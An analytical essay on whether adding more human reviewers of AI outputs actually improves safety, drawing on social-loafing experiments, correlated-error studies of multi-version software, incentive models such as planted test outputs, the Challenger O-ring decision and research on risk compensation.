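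In the running example, a reviewer who found 25% fewer harmful outputs would catch 60% of them instead of 80%. Two such reviewers with independent errors would let 32 through, which is still fewer than the 40 that one careful reviewer lets through, but most of the benefit of hiring the second reviewer would be lost.

### Checking one after another

In those experiments, both people watched the same system at the same time. Reviewers of AI output often work in sequence, and the evidence for loafing is weaker in that arrangement. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search blurry images that imitated mammograms for the letter E. Only one image in ten contained the letter. Participants had to move a small window over an image to bring each part into focus, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much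 of the image they looked at.

The first experiment had 60 participants. Some worked alone, some believed they were the first of two inspectors, and others believed they were the second. Nobody saw a partner's marks. Cymek had predicted that both inspectors would loaf, but neither did. People working alone found 40% of the letters. Pairs together found 71%, slightly more than the 64% or so expected from two people working alone. Pairs also made more false alarms, three in 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

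In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's. The marks were always right for the first three quarters of the session. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than first inspectors (8.9 seconds) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). In the last quarter, when the scripted partner marked nothing, second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone, and pairs again did far better than one person.

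These null results could have missed moderate loafing, because Cymek chose the sample sizes to detect large differences between groups. An earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey did find loafing when people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a highly reliable partner's verdicts before giving their own reduced their checking substantially, while those who couldn't see the verdicts did not. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

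The experiments suggest that loafing is most likely when people are busy with something else, can see that a colleague is reliable, and expect nobody to look at their individual results. Many workplaces that review AI output meet all these conditions. However, most of the evidence comes from one research group at the Technical University of Berlin, whose participants were largely students doing unfamiliar tasks for an hour or so. People who know they are in an experiment may try harder than they would at work, so loafing could be more common outside the laboratory. But professionals also have reputations to protect and patients or customers to think about, which could make it less common.

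### How far checking less is a choice

On the incentive view, people decide how much effort to put into checking, so they can decide to check more if the rewards change. But they may not respond this way if their attention has slipped without their noticing.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment that fits the second possibility better. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and others after a robot arm appeared to inspect them. The robot's marks were right until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five defects. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those working alone found 4.2. The two groups spent the same time searching, uncovered the same share of each board, and reported the same effort. The students who followed the robot had apparently looked at some defects without noticing them.

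If this happens with AI output, a manager who monitors how long reviewers spend on each item would notice nothing wrong. Even a lone reviewer may already be loafing, because the AI has worked on the task first. The study is small, and it compares people who work after a machine with people who work alone, so it doesn't show how a second human reviewer would behave.

Recent interviews with people who use AI at work support both accounts. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system, much as an economist would expect. One said they examined the AI's work closely at first but became "mindless" after seeing that it did a good job. But another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and several recognized the problem only when an output was plainly wrong. The participants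 oversaw AI alone, so the interviews show how an individual's attention slips but not how a colleague affects it.

AI also makes it easier for reviewers to pretend to check. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models scientists whom a journal asks to review a paper. Each can decline, do the work, or accept and let an AI write the review. Once AI is good enough, less conscientious scientists who used to decline find it worthwhile to accept and let the AI do the work. The editor then has more reviewers to choose from but gets less real effort from the average one. This result is theoretical, but an organization that asks for volunteers to check AI outputs should expect something similar if nobody can tell a careful verdict from an AI-generated one.

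The group setting can also change how much people feel they contribute. In an experiment reported in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs discussed a decision with an AI. The way the AI took part affected how much loafing one member of the pair reported, but not how much the other did. The pairs were not checking for errors, however, and people's reports of their own effort are weak evidence. In both of Cymek's experiments on blurry images, for example, everybody claimed to have worked hard.

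### Giving each reviewer a reason to check

Defenders of redundancy can accept all of this but blame how organizations divide responsibility. In Diekmann's game, a manager can remove the risk that nobody checks by naming one person who must, but then the other reviewers have no reason to check. To get the benefit of two checks, the organization has to make each person answerable for their own check, whatever their colleague does. The 2018 experiment directly supports this, because expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the team's advantage. However, the experiment lasted only a single session, and reviewers who expect feedback every week for a year may come to care less about it.

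Identifying each person's work can conflict with keeping reviewers apart. When the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks, the first inspectors searched somewhat longer than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have done so because a colleague could judge their work. The second inspectors, who could rely on those marks, were quicker than the first. An organization can get most of the benefit of both practices by hiding the verdicts until everyone has decided and then comparing them.

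Such comparisons don't have to be precise. *How to share it out* (2017) answers Holmström by showing that even a noisy ranking of who worked harder can restore the incentive to make the best effort. Two reviewers of the same AI outputs could be ranked by how many harmful outputs each caught that the other missed. The ranking would depend heavily on luck when harmful outputs are rare, and a reviewer could also move up by objecting to everything.

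Paying for individual catches has the same two weaknesses. A careful reviewer might go days without finding a harmful output, and the organization can't tell whether that is because there were none. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way around this. An employer wants a monitor to watch a worker, but watching takes effort and only the monitor knows what they saw. If the worker always behaves, the monitor can report "nothing wrong" without looking. The employer therefore secretly asks the worker to break the rules now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell which occasions the employer has arranged, and so has reason to watch all the time. Rahman calls the result *virtual* enforcement because the worker almost always, but not always, behaves as the employer wants.

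When people review AI output, the organization can plant outputs it already knows to be harmful, rather than ask a worker to misbehave, and remove them before they reach anyone. Cymek notes that airports do something similar when they insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of bags so that screeners find threats more often. The purpose here is to give people a reason to look, though planted outputs can also be used to measure how much reviewers miss.

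The reward for catching a plant has to be large enough to justify the effort of checking. Suppose that checking an output takes effort a reviewer values at 50 cents, that one output in 100 is a plant, and that a careful reviewer catches 80% of the plants. Checking is then worth the effort if each catch earns at least $62.50. Over 10,000 outputs, the rewards would total about $5,000 for each reviewer. The organization could halve the reward per catch by planting twice as many, but it would have to create the extra plants, and reviewers would spend more time checking them. It would also need to penalize reviewers for blocking outputs it knows to be sound, since otherwise they could collect every reward by rejecting everything unread.

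With this arrangement, a reviewer's reward no longer depends on how many colleagues they have. A fifth reviewer has as much reason to check as the first, which removes the free-riding in both Holmström's model and Diekmann's. This works only as long as the plants look like real harmful outputs and the reviewers don't warn each other about them. Reviewers who sit next to each other may well share warnings, particularly if they see the plants as a trap set by management.

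*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of guardians, each checking the one before. It assumes that they have no ethical motives and that any two neighbors can agree to overlook each other's failures. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. This is a worst case, since real reviewers usually have some conscience. Still, it suggests that adding a third person to check the second is a poor remedy when reviewers cover for each other, and that the people who test reviewers by planting faulty outputs and counting how many are caught should not be the reviewers' colleagues.

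## Do several reviewers of the same AI output make independent errors?

Even if incentives work and two reviewers read every output with care, they may still miss the same ones. Landau's multiplication rule fails if they do, and Sagan expected safeguards that look independent on paper to fail together. The correlation between the reviewers' misses, *r*, measures the problem. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same outputs. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of harmful outputs, the share that both miss is

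*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second is what correlation adds. The table applies the formula to the running example when every reviewer must approve, assuming that false rejections are as strongly correlated as misses.

| Correlation | Harmful outputs that pass, out of 200 | Sound outputs blocked, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 956 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 839 |
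| 0.5 | 24 | 723 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 606 |
| 1 | 40 | 490 |

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 60% of the 40 harmful outputs that got past the first, rather than the 20% expected if their errors were independent. Letting the second reviewer block outputs then does half as much good and half as much harm, but the organization pays for the same amount of reading.

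As calculated earlier, if a second reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors the first misses, a little shirking is enough to make adding the second reviewer reduce reliability. That catch rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between the reviewers' errors. So it matters a great deal whether the true correlation for human reviewers is closer to 0.1 or 0.7.

### Outputs that are hard for everyone

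Reviewers who never meet can still make correlated errors, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this effect for *N-version programming* in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and usually takes the majority's answer.

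The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Each harmful output has a difficulty, *d*, which is the chance that a typical reviewer misses it. Two reviewers who judge that output separately both miss it with probability *d*². Averaged over all harmful outputs, the chance that both miss is *q*² plus the variance of *d*, where *q* is the average difficulty. Multiplying the two reviewers' average miss rates gives *q*², which is correct only if every output is equally hard. The correlation between their misses is the variance divided by *q*(1 − *q*).

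Suppose that 160 of the 200 harmful outputs in the running example are easy and 40 are hard, and that each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.56.

| Reviewers and rule | Harmful outputs that pass if all are equally hard | If 40 are hard and 160 are easy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
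| Two, all must approve | 8 | 26 |
| Three, all must approve | 1.6 | 20.5 |
| Five, all must approve | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Three, majority decides | 20.8 | 37.0 |
| Five, majority decides | 11.6 | 37.9 |

When every reviewer must approve an output, each added reviewer still helps, though much less than the multiplication rule predicts. Majority rule loses nearly all its value, and five reviewers do slightly worse than three. An output that fools 80% of people will probably fool most members of any group, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee similarly asked whether software failures keep falling as an organization adds versions or whether there is a best number.

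### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

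The programs rarely failed. Six passed all of the million tests, and the average program failed about 700. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. A common teacher did not explain the mistakes, since every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities.

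Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the way the programmers had worked. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis describes a stricter process, with rules to isolate the teams and make their products differ. The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

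Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for such shared failures. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification had settled so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence, and one of the critics had worked on it. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether programmers fail independently.

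But their own figures show that redundancy still helped a great deal. When three programs voted, they failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs' errors had been independent, they would have failed about once. Voting therefore removed about 94% of the failures, but the failure rate was still about 40 times what independence would predict. This gap matters most where safety depends on extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes the same point about software that Downer made about aircraft: no test can confirm independence at such rates.

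Reviewers miss far more than these programs did, so the same correlation would increase their joint failures proportionally less. Averaged over all pairs of programs, the correlation between failures works out at only about 0.02. For programs that fail less than once in 1,000 tests, that makes joint failures about 26 times as common as they would be if failures were independent. For two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful outputs, it would raise the number that both miss from 8 in 200 to 8.6. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't show how much correlation an organization should expect among its reviewers.

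### Shared instructions and a shared AI answer

Shared training adds to the correlation between reviewers' errors. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programmers with the same background or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way, and gaps in the specification lead them all to make mistakes. Reviewers who share a trainer and a checklist also risk making the same errors.

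Shared instructions can still be useful because they also help reviewers find mistakes. Suppose a checklist halves each reviewer's miss rate, from 20% to 10%. Two reviewers who use it will let through fewer harmful outputs than two independent reviewers without it, as long as the correlation between their misses is below one third. At a correlation of 0.5, they let through 11 of 200 harmful outputs instead of 8, but that is still far fewer than the 20 that one reviewer with the checklist would let through.

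Reviewers also see the same AI answer, often with the same explanation. Their errors become correlated when the AI's explanations make some harmful outputs more convincing than others, because reviewers then tend to miss the same ones. If the explanations made every harmful output equally convincing, each reviewer would miss more of them, but the misses would be no more correlated.

A second AI that tells the reviewers whether an output is sound can have a stronger effect. In the example with 40 hard outputs, those 40 could be harmful outputs that the second AI wrongly cleared, while it correctly flagged the other 160. If each reviewer misses 5% of the flagged outputs and 80% of the cleared ones, two reviewers let 26 harmful outputs through, even if all 200 would have been equally hard to judge without the second AI.

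Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten versions of an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind. People used it to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and the versions showed them different amounts of information. People relied on the fact-checker too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when it displayed only search results and selected evidence.

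An AI assistant that gives recommendations can still make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt collection cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who hadn't responded. Some had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the case files. These students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without the assistant, and about a quarter faster.

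The quotations may explain why the students caught so many of the assistant's mistakes, since checking a quoted passage is easier than searching 55 pages for it. The study is weaker evidence about missed defects, because much of the gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases, and some requirements had so few defects that one or two cases could change the result. The students also worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether two people with the same assistant would miss the same defects.

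The 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues did use pairs, who made as many errors as one person. Both partners may have relied on the same automation and missed the same problems, or each could have checked less because the other was there. For example, two reviewers let through about 40 of 200 harmful outputs if each misses 20% and they miss the same ones, or if each misses about 45% and their errors are independent. The number of joint errors alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations, which call for different remedies.

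### Estimating the correlation between people

Published results on individual reviewers allow a rough estimate of how correlated their errors are. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed 18%, 23% and 69% of the three kinds of wrong values. If the three kinds were equally common, two people working separately would both miss about 19% of the wrong values, compared with 13% if their misses were independent. The correlation would be about 0.23. The true figure is probably higher, because some wrong values within each kind must also have been harder to spot than others.

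Before testing the assistant, Jain and colleagues had 475 people check 1,918 AI-written sentences without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority rating, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A majority of five equally accurate raters with independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time, so pooling the ratings produced little more than a third of the expected gain.

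Different patterns of difficulty could produce that result, so it doesn't determine the correlation between reviewers' errors. If difficulty varies smoothly from sentence to sentence, the correlation is about 0.3. If about a fifth of the sentences are ones that everyone gets wrong and the rest are easy, it is about 0.7. In the running example, two reviewers would let through about 18 harmful outputs in the first case and 30 in the second. Both are well above the 8 expected if errors were independent, and below the 40 expected if both reviewers missed the same outputs.

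Xu and colleagues also collected several human answers to each question, including questions that tested whether people could detect deception. On one set of 60 questions, called Web of Lies, individuals were right 73.3% of the time, and so was the majority. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three equally accurate raters would have been right at least 82% of the time. On another set, Hidden Agenda, pooling answers raised accuracy from 77.8% to 83.3%. These sets are too small to be conclusive, but reviewers are likely to make the same errors when judging deception, since a good lie is meant to convince whoever reads it.

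Scientific peer reviewers, by contrast, often seem to judge the same paper differently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. It paired each of one human reviewer's criticisms with each of another's, and in only about 3% of the pairs were both reviewers making the same criticism of the same part of the paper. It also cites experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS in which two committees separately reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

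Reviewers who notice different things can still miss many of the same faults. If a paper has 40 faults and each of two reviewers finds eight, at least 24 escape both, even if their lists don't overlap. Two reviewers who decided by coin toss would often disagree, and their errors would be independent, but their reviews would be useless. A low correlation between reviewers' errors is valuable only if it doesn't come with a much higher miss rate.

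None of these studies directly measured how often two people miss the same harmful AI outputs. The closest estimates, from Beck and from Jain and colleagues, suggest that a second reviewer who is as careful as the first will help, but considerably less than Landau's calculation implies.

### Making reviewers more independent

Defenders of redundancy can reply that an organization can make reviewers' errors less correlated by asking them to reach their own answers before they see the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on the AI.

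Having reviewers work out their own answer before they see the AI's suits some tasks much better than others. A reviewer can find an emissions figure in a company report and then compare it with the AI's, though this takes longer than confirming a figure already on the screen. A reviewer of a large software change would have to write much of the code themselves, which removes most of the reason for using AI.

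Hiding a colleague's verdict costs less, and it kept people from loafing in Cymek and Manzey's experiments. An organization may reveal the verdict by accident if it sends the second reviewer only approved outputs, because the reviewer then knows that a colleague approved every one. To hide the verdict, the organization has to send the rejected outputs too. In the running example, that adds 650 checks at $2 each, or $1,300, to the $18,700 that the second reviewer already costs.

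Neither practice makes a hard output easier to review. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, some of them 3,000 miles apart, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

Choosing reviewers who find different outputs hard reduces that part of the correlation. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, and finds that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Suppose half of the 200 harmful outputs contain medical errors and half contain legal errors. A doctor misses 5% of the medical errors and 35% of the legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse, so each misses 20% overall. Two doctors would let through 12.5 harmful outputs on average, but a doctor and a lawyer would let through only 3.5. Independent errors would let through 8.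 The doctor and lawyer do better than that because each rarely misses the kind of error that the other misses most often.

The drawback is that the organization must find and train two kinds of reviewer, and the doctor still has to look for legal errors. If each reviewer checks only their own specialty, every error gets one check. The doctor then misses five medical errors and the lawyer misses five legal ones, so ten harmful outputs get through. That is still far fewer than with two doctors who both read everything, or with one reviewer, and it requires less reading. One check by a specialist can therefore catch more errors than two checks by generalists, as long as the organization knows which kinds of error to expect.

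Reviewers can also work from different evidence. Jain and colleagues let their AI decide the cases on which it was confident and sent the other 280 to people. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw only the evidence the AI had found. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and showing them the AI's verdict became harmful. Giving each reviewer different evidence might reduce shared errors further, though this experiment didn't test that. Even an independent reviewer will miss the error if they lack the decisive document.

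### A person or a second AI

Ghanem argues that a person usually provides a more independent check on an AI than another AI does, because the person's errors are less closely related to the first AI's. AI systems often learn from overlapping data, even when different companies build them, so a second system may miss the same flaws that the first tends to produce. People learn in other ways, and Ghanem notes that small changes to an image that completely fool a machine affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look.

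In his view, whether two checkers make independent errors depends on the particular pair and the task, so an organization has to measure their independence, even when one of them is human. Knight and Leveson showed that people share blind spots with one another, and a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view may adopt its mistakes.

The evidence mostly supports his comparison. In the peer review study by Kim and colleagues, the overlap was about 21% between two AI reviewers, 5% between an AI and a person, and 3% between two people. Ghanem also reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus ran a new version of Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs often failed together, particularly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting among three still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so a second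 or third AI is still quite useful.

Human errors are not fully independent of AI errors either. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people answered without seeing the AI's answers. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority of people were right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the majority was right and the AI was wrong. The majority was therefore right on about 60% of the questions the AI got right, but on only about 29% of those the AI got wrong. This is a correlation of roughly 0.3 between human and AI errors, and it would probably be higher if people saw the AI's answer first.

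The choice between a person and an AI as the second checker also depends on accuracy. If the first checker misses 20% of harmful outputs, adding a person who misses 30%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the first checker's, would let about 8% through. An AI that misses only 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, would do equally well. As AI checkers become more accurate, a person's greater independence has to make up for a larger difference in skill. But Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that the errors of different AI systems become more alike as the systems become more capable, so the AI's advantage may grow more slowly than its accuracy suggests.

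## Do organizations take more risk once more people are checking?

If one reviewer lets through 40 harmful outputs, two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 let through 24. But an organization may respond to the extra check by releasing more outputs or using the AI for riskier work, which Sagan called overcompensation. This can cancel the gain even if both reviewers work as carefully as ever.

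Adding a layer of checking can lead people to believe that the system is safer and then to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. This sequence can break at any point. If a hospital adds a pharmacist to check AI-drafted replies and nobody else knows, nobody else will change what they do. Even if everyone knows, the hospital may not send more replies, because the number may depend only on how many patients write in.

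Adding the pharmacist as a second reviewer can lead different people to take more risk. The clinician who submits the AI's drafts might stop correcting them before submitting them. The first reviewer might read as closely as before but approve doubtful drafts, expecting the pharmacist to catch the bad ones. The hospital might let the AI write about drug doses, which it would not have allowed with one reviewer.

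The hospital's response could do the most harm. If the pharmacist misses 20% of harmful drafts and errs independently of the first reviewer, only the original 40 would get through even if the first reviewer approved everything. The harm has no such limit if the hospital triples the number of drafts or moves to more dangerous subjects.

Taking more risk after adding a safeguard can be reasonable. A driver with better brakes can drive a little faster, and an organization may use part of a safety gain to increase output. The safeguard backfires only if the added risk outweighs the added protection. This is most likely when people overestimate the protection or when somebody else suffers the harm.

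### *Challenger* and the second O-ring

Sagan's main example is the decision to launch *Challenger* on January 28, 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol asked for a delay because the morning forecast was about 26°F and they feared the cold would stop the rings from sealing. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, then withdrew the advice the same night.

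In the passage from Sagan's article that Farnam Street reprints, all four senior Thiokol managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. One of them later explained that if the first ring was slow to seal, they thought "the secondary O-ring would seat." They had not considered that the cold could stiffen both rings, as it did.

Even Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, had relied on the second ring before. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, in bench tests, the ring had kept contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. He called this his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions.

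But the second ring was a doubtful backup, and some NASA engineers had said so for years. The Presidential Commission describes a 1977 test in which pressure inside the booster bent the joint open instead of closed, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup. Managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases, and some documents kept the old classification long afterwards.

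Thiokol's design had included the second ring from the start, which weakens Sagan's interpretation because there was no earlier period with one ring in which NASA might have been more careful. The case shows a slightly different failure, in which people trusted a backup after tests had cast doubt on it.

The second ring may also have done harm in a way closer to Perrow's theory. Thiokol had based the joint on the Titan rocket's, which had one ring, and lengthened part of it to fit the second. The longer part bent more easily under pressure. The second ring also allowed technicians to test the seal by forcing air into the joint. Engineers later concluded that the higher pressures NASA adopted for this test were blowing holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could reach the first ring through them.

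### Two rival explanations of the launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the launch to what she calls the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization gradually comes to treat a warning sign as normal. In *System Effects*, she describes how engineers found damaged O-rings after some flights, judged the damage acceptable and became more confident each time a shuttle returned. The Commission's account supports her. Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. By 1984, Thiokol had calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and it justified further flights with a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed.

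The other explanation is production pressure, meaning that officials knowingly accepted more danger to keep to the flight schedule. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of the damage to the rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. According to testimony, on the evening before the launch he asked Thiokol whether it expected him to wait until April. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) presents a view of the disaster somewhat different from Vaughan's, formed after its author read the memoir of Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who was at the launch site.

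Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger* doubts that pressure alone explains the decision to launch, because NASA had delayed many earlier launches, some for safety, and had postponed this one the day before because of crosswinds. The article adds that the Commission's televised hearings featured seven of the 15 engineers on the final teleconference, and that all seven had opposed the launch. That selection could have made the decision look more like a deliberate gamble than it was.

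The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 helps to separate the explanations. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and striking shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept this much as it had accepted damaged O-rings. But NASA's redundancy rule exempted the heat shield, so there was no backup to reassure anyone. An organization can evidently come to accept danger without believing that it has a backup. That favors Vaughan's explanation, though it doesn't rule out schedule pressure, which she treats as part of NASA's culture rather than as a reason to break the rules.

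Vaughan's theory is less good at explaining why Thiokol's managers advised against the launch and then approved it within a few hours. Sagan asks why, if they were merely following procedure, they did not demand more data or wait for a warmer afternoon. His answer, that the second ring reassured them, fits what one manager said but does not explain why NASA was so reluctant to accept their original advice. Most plausibly, the second ring gave the managers an argument for a launch they already had other reasons to want. The case is therefore decent evidence that belief in a backup can tip a decision, but weak evidence that adding a backup makes an organization take more risk overall.

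### Seat belts and safety caps

Economists have looked for overcompensation in larger datasets, starting with cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) studied the safety devices that the US government had required since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had responded by taking more risk. In his time-series data, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

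Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a useful test of whether seat belts make drivers more reckless. Belts don't protect people outside the car, so their deaths should rise if drivers take more risks. According to Time, the risk researcher John Adams argues that drivers who feel safe do endanger others in this way.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) applied the test to American seat belt laws in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. They used data on how many people in each state wore belts, and allowed for the possibility that states with more dangerous roads had more reason to promote belt use. Wearing belts reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it increased the danger to people outside the car. But the reduction in deaths was much smaller than the government had estimated. Part of the reason may be that drivers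 wearing belts took more risks, with an effect too small for the study to detect. It may also be that the most reckless drivers tended to be the last to buckle up.

Sagan's example of aspirin bottles is more disputed than he suggests. W. Kip Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, found that child-resistant caps had not significantly reduced aspirin poisonings beyond the existing downward trend. Poisonings from other painkillers, many of which had no such caps, went up. He suggested that the caps had lulled parents into being less careful with all medicines. But many families were switching from aspirin to other painkillers in those years, so it is hard to be confident that the caps caused the increase. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the packaging had cut child deaths from aspirin by about a third. His agency enforces the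 packaging rule, but a reduction of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents' carelessness cancelled out the caps' entire benefit.

These studies can't show how often compensation happens, because researchers tend to study safeguards they already suspect of causing it. The studies suggest it is safer to expect compensation that is partial or too small to detect. Compensation could cancel a safeguard's whole benefit, but the best-known claims that this has happened are disputed. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, overcompensation alone did not make security worse. That result is consistent with this expectation, but it depends on assumptions about behavior.

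An organization that reviews AI outputs may respond to added safety by taking more risk, and may do so more than a driver does. A driver who speeds risks their own life, whereas a company that releases more AI outputs earns more from them, and much of the harm falls on its customers. Managers also know when they added a reviewer, and may have hired one to expand. These are reasons to look for this kind of compensation in AI review, but they don't show that it is common there.

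### How much growth cancels a second reviewer

If a second reviewer with independent errors cuts false approvals from 40 to 8 in every 10,000 outputs, the organization can release five times as many outputs before total harm returns to its old level. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same outputs, there is much less room. With a miss rate of *q* and a correlation of *r*, volume can grow by a factor of

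1 / (*q* + *r* × (1 − *q*)).

| Correlation | Harmful outputs that pass, per 10,000 reviewed | Growth in volume that brings harm back to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 24 | 1.67 times |
| 0.75 | 32 | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 40 | none |

An organization that relied on the multiplication rule would think it could safely increase its volume fivefold. If it did so and the correlation was really 0.5, 120 harmful outputs would get through, three times as many as before it hired the second reviewer.

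Riskier uses also reduce the safety margin that a second reviewer adds. If the share of harmful outputs rises from 2% to 2.6% and volume grows by 30%, harm before review rises by 69%. At a correlation of 0.5, these two modest increases are just enough to cancel the second reviewer's benefit. If the new uses also do more damage per failure, even smaller increases would cancel it.

The table also assumes that reviewers stay as accurate when they have more to read. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent offices that they may not. When a promotion leaves examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. If volume in the running example only doubled, two reviewers with independent errors would let through as many harmful outputs as one reviewer at the original volume once each missed about 32% of them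 instead of 20%.

Naito gives a similar calculation for a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. The numbers are illustrative and don't show how often volume triples. The result is the same whether volume tripled because people trusted the better screening or only because AI made applications easier to write.

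Growth can increase the total harm from AI outputs and still make patients safer overall. With two reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, about 0.26% of released outputs are harmful. Patients as a whole are safer if the extra AI replies replace ones that hurried clinicians would have got wrong more often than that. But if nobody would otherwise have sent those messages, each harmful one adds to the harm patients face. To tell whether growth has made patients worse off, an organization needs to know what the extra outputs replace.

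### Does required oversight encourage riskier AI?

The best-known argument that human review encourages riskier uses of AI is about governments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the requirement legitimizes flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. On this account, the agency overcompensates for the safeguard by adopting a system it could not otherwise have defended.

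Many experiments show people failing to correct algorithms. Green has much weaker evidence that requiring human oversight leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. The text of a policy can show that policymakers relied on human oversight, but not that an agency would have rejected the system without it. To establish that, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without the requirement and see which adopted riskier systems.

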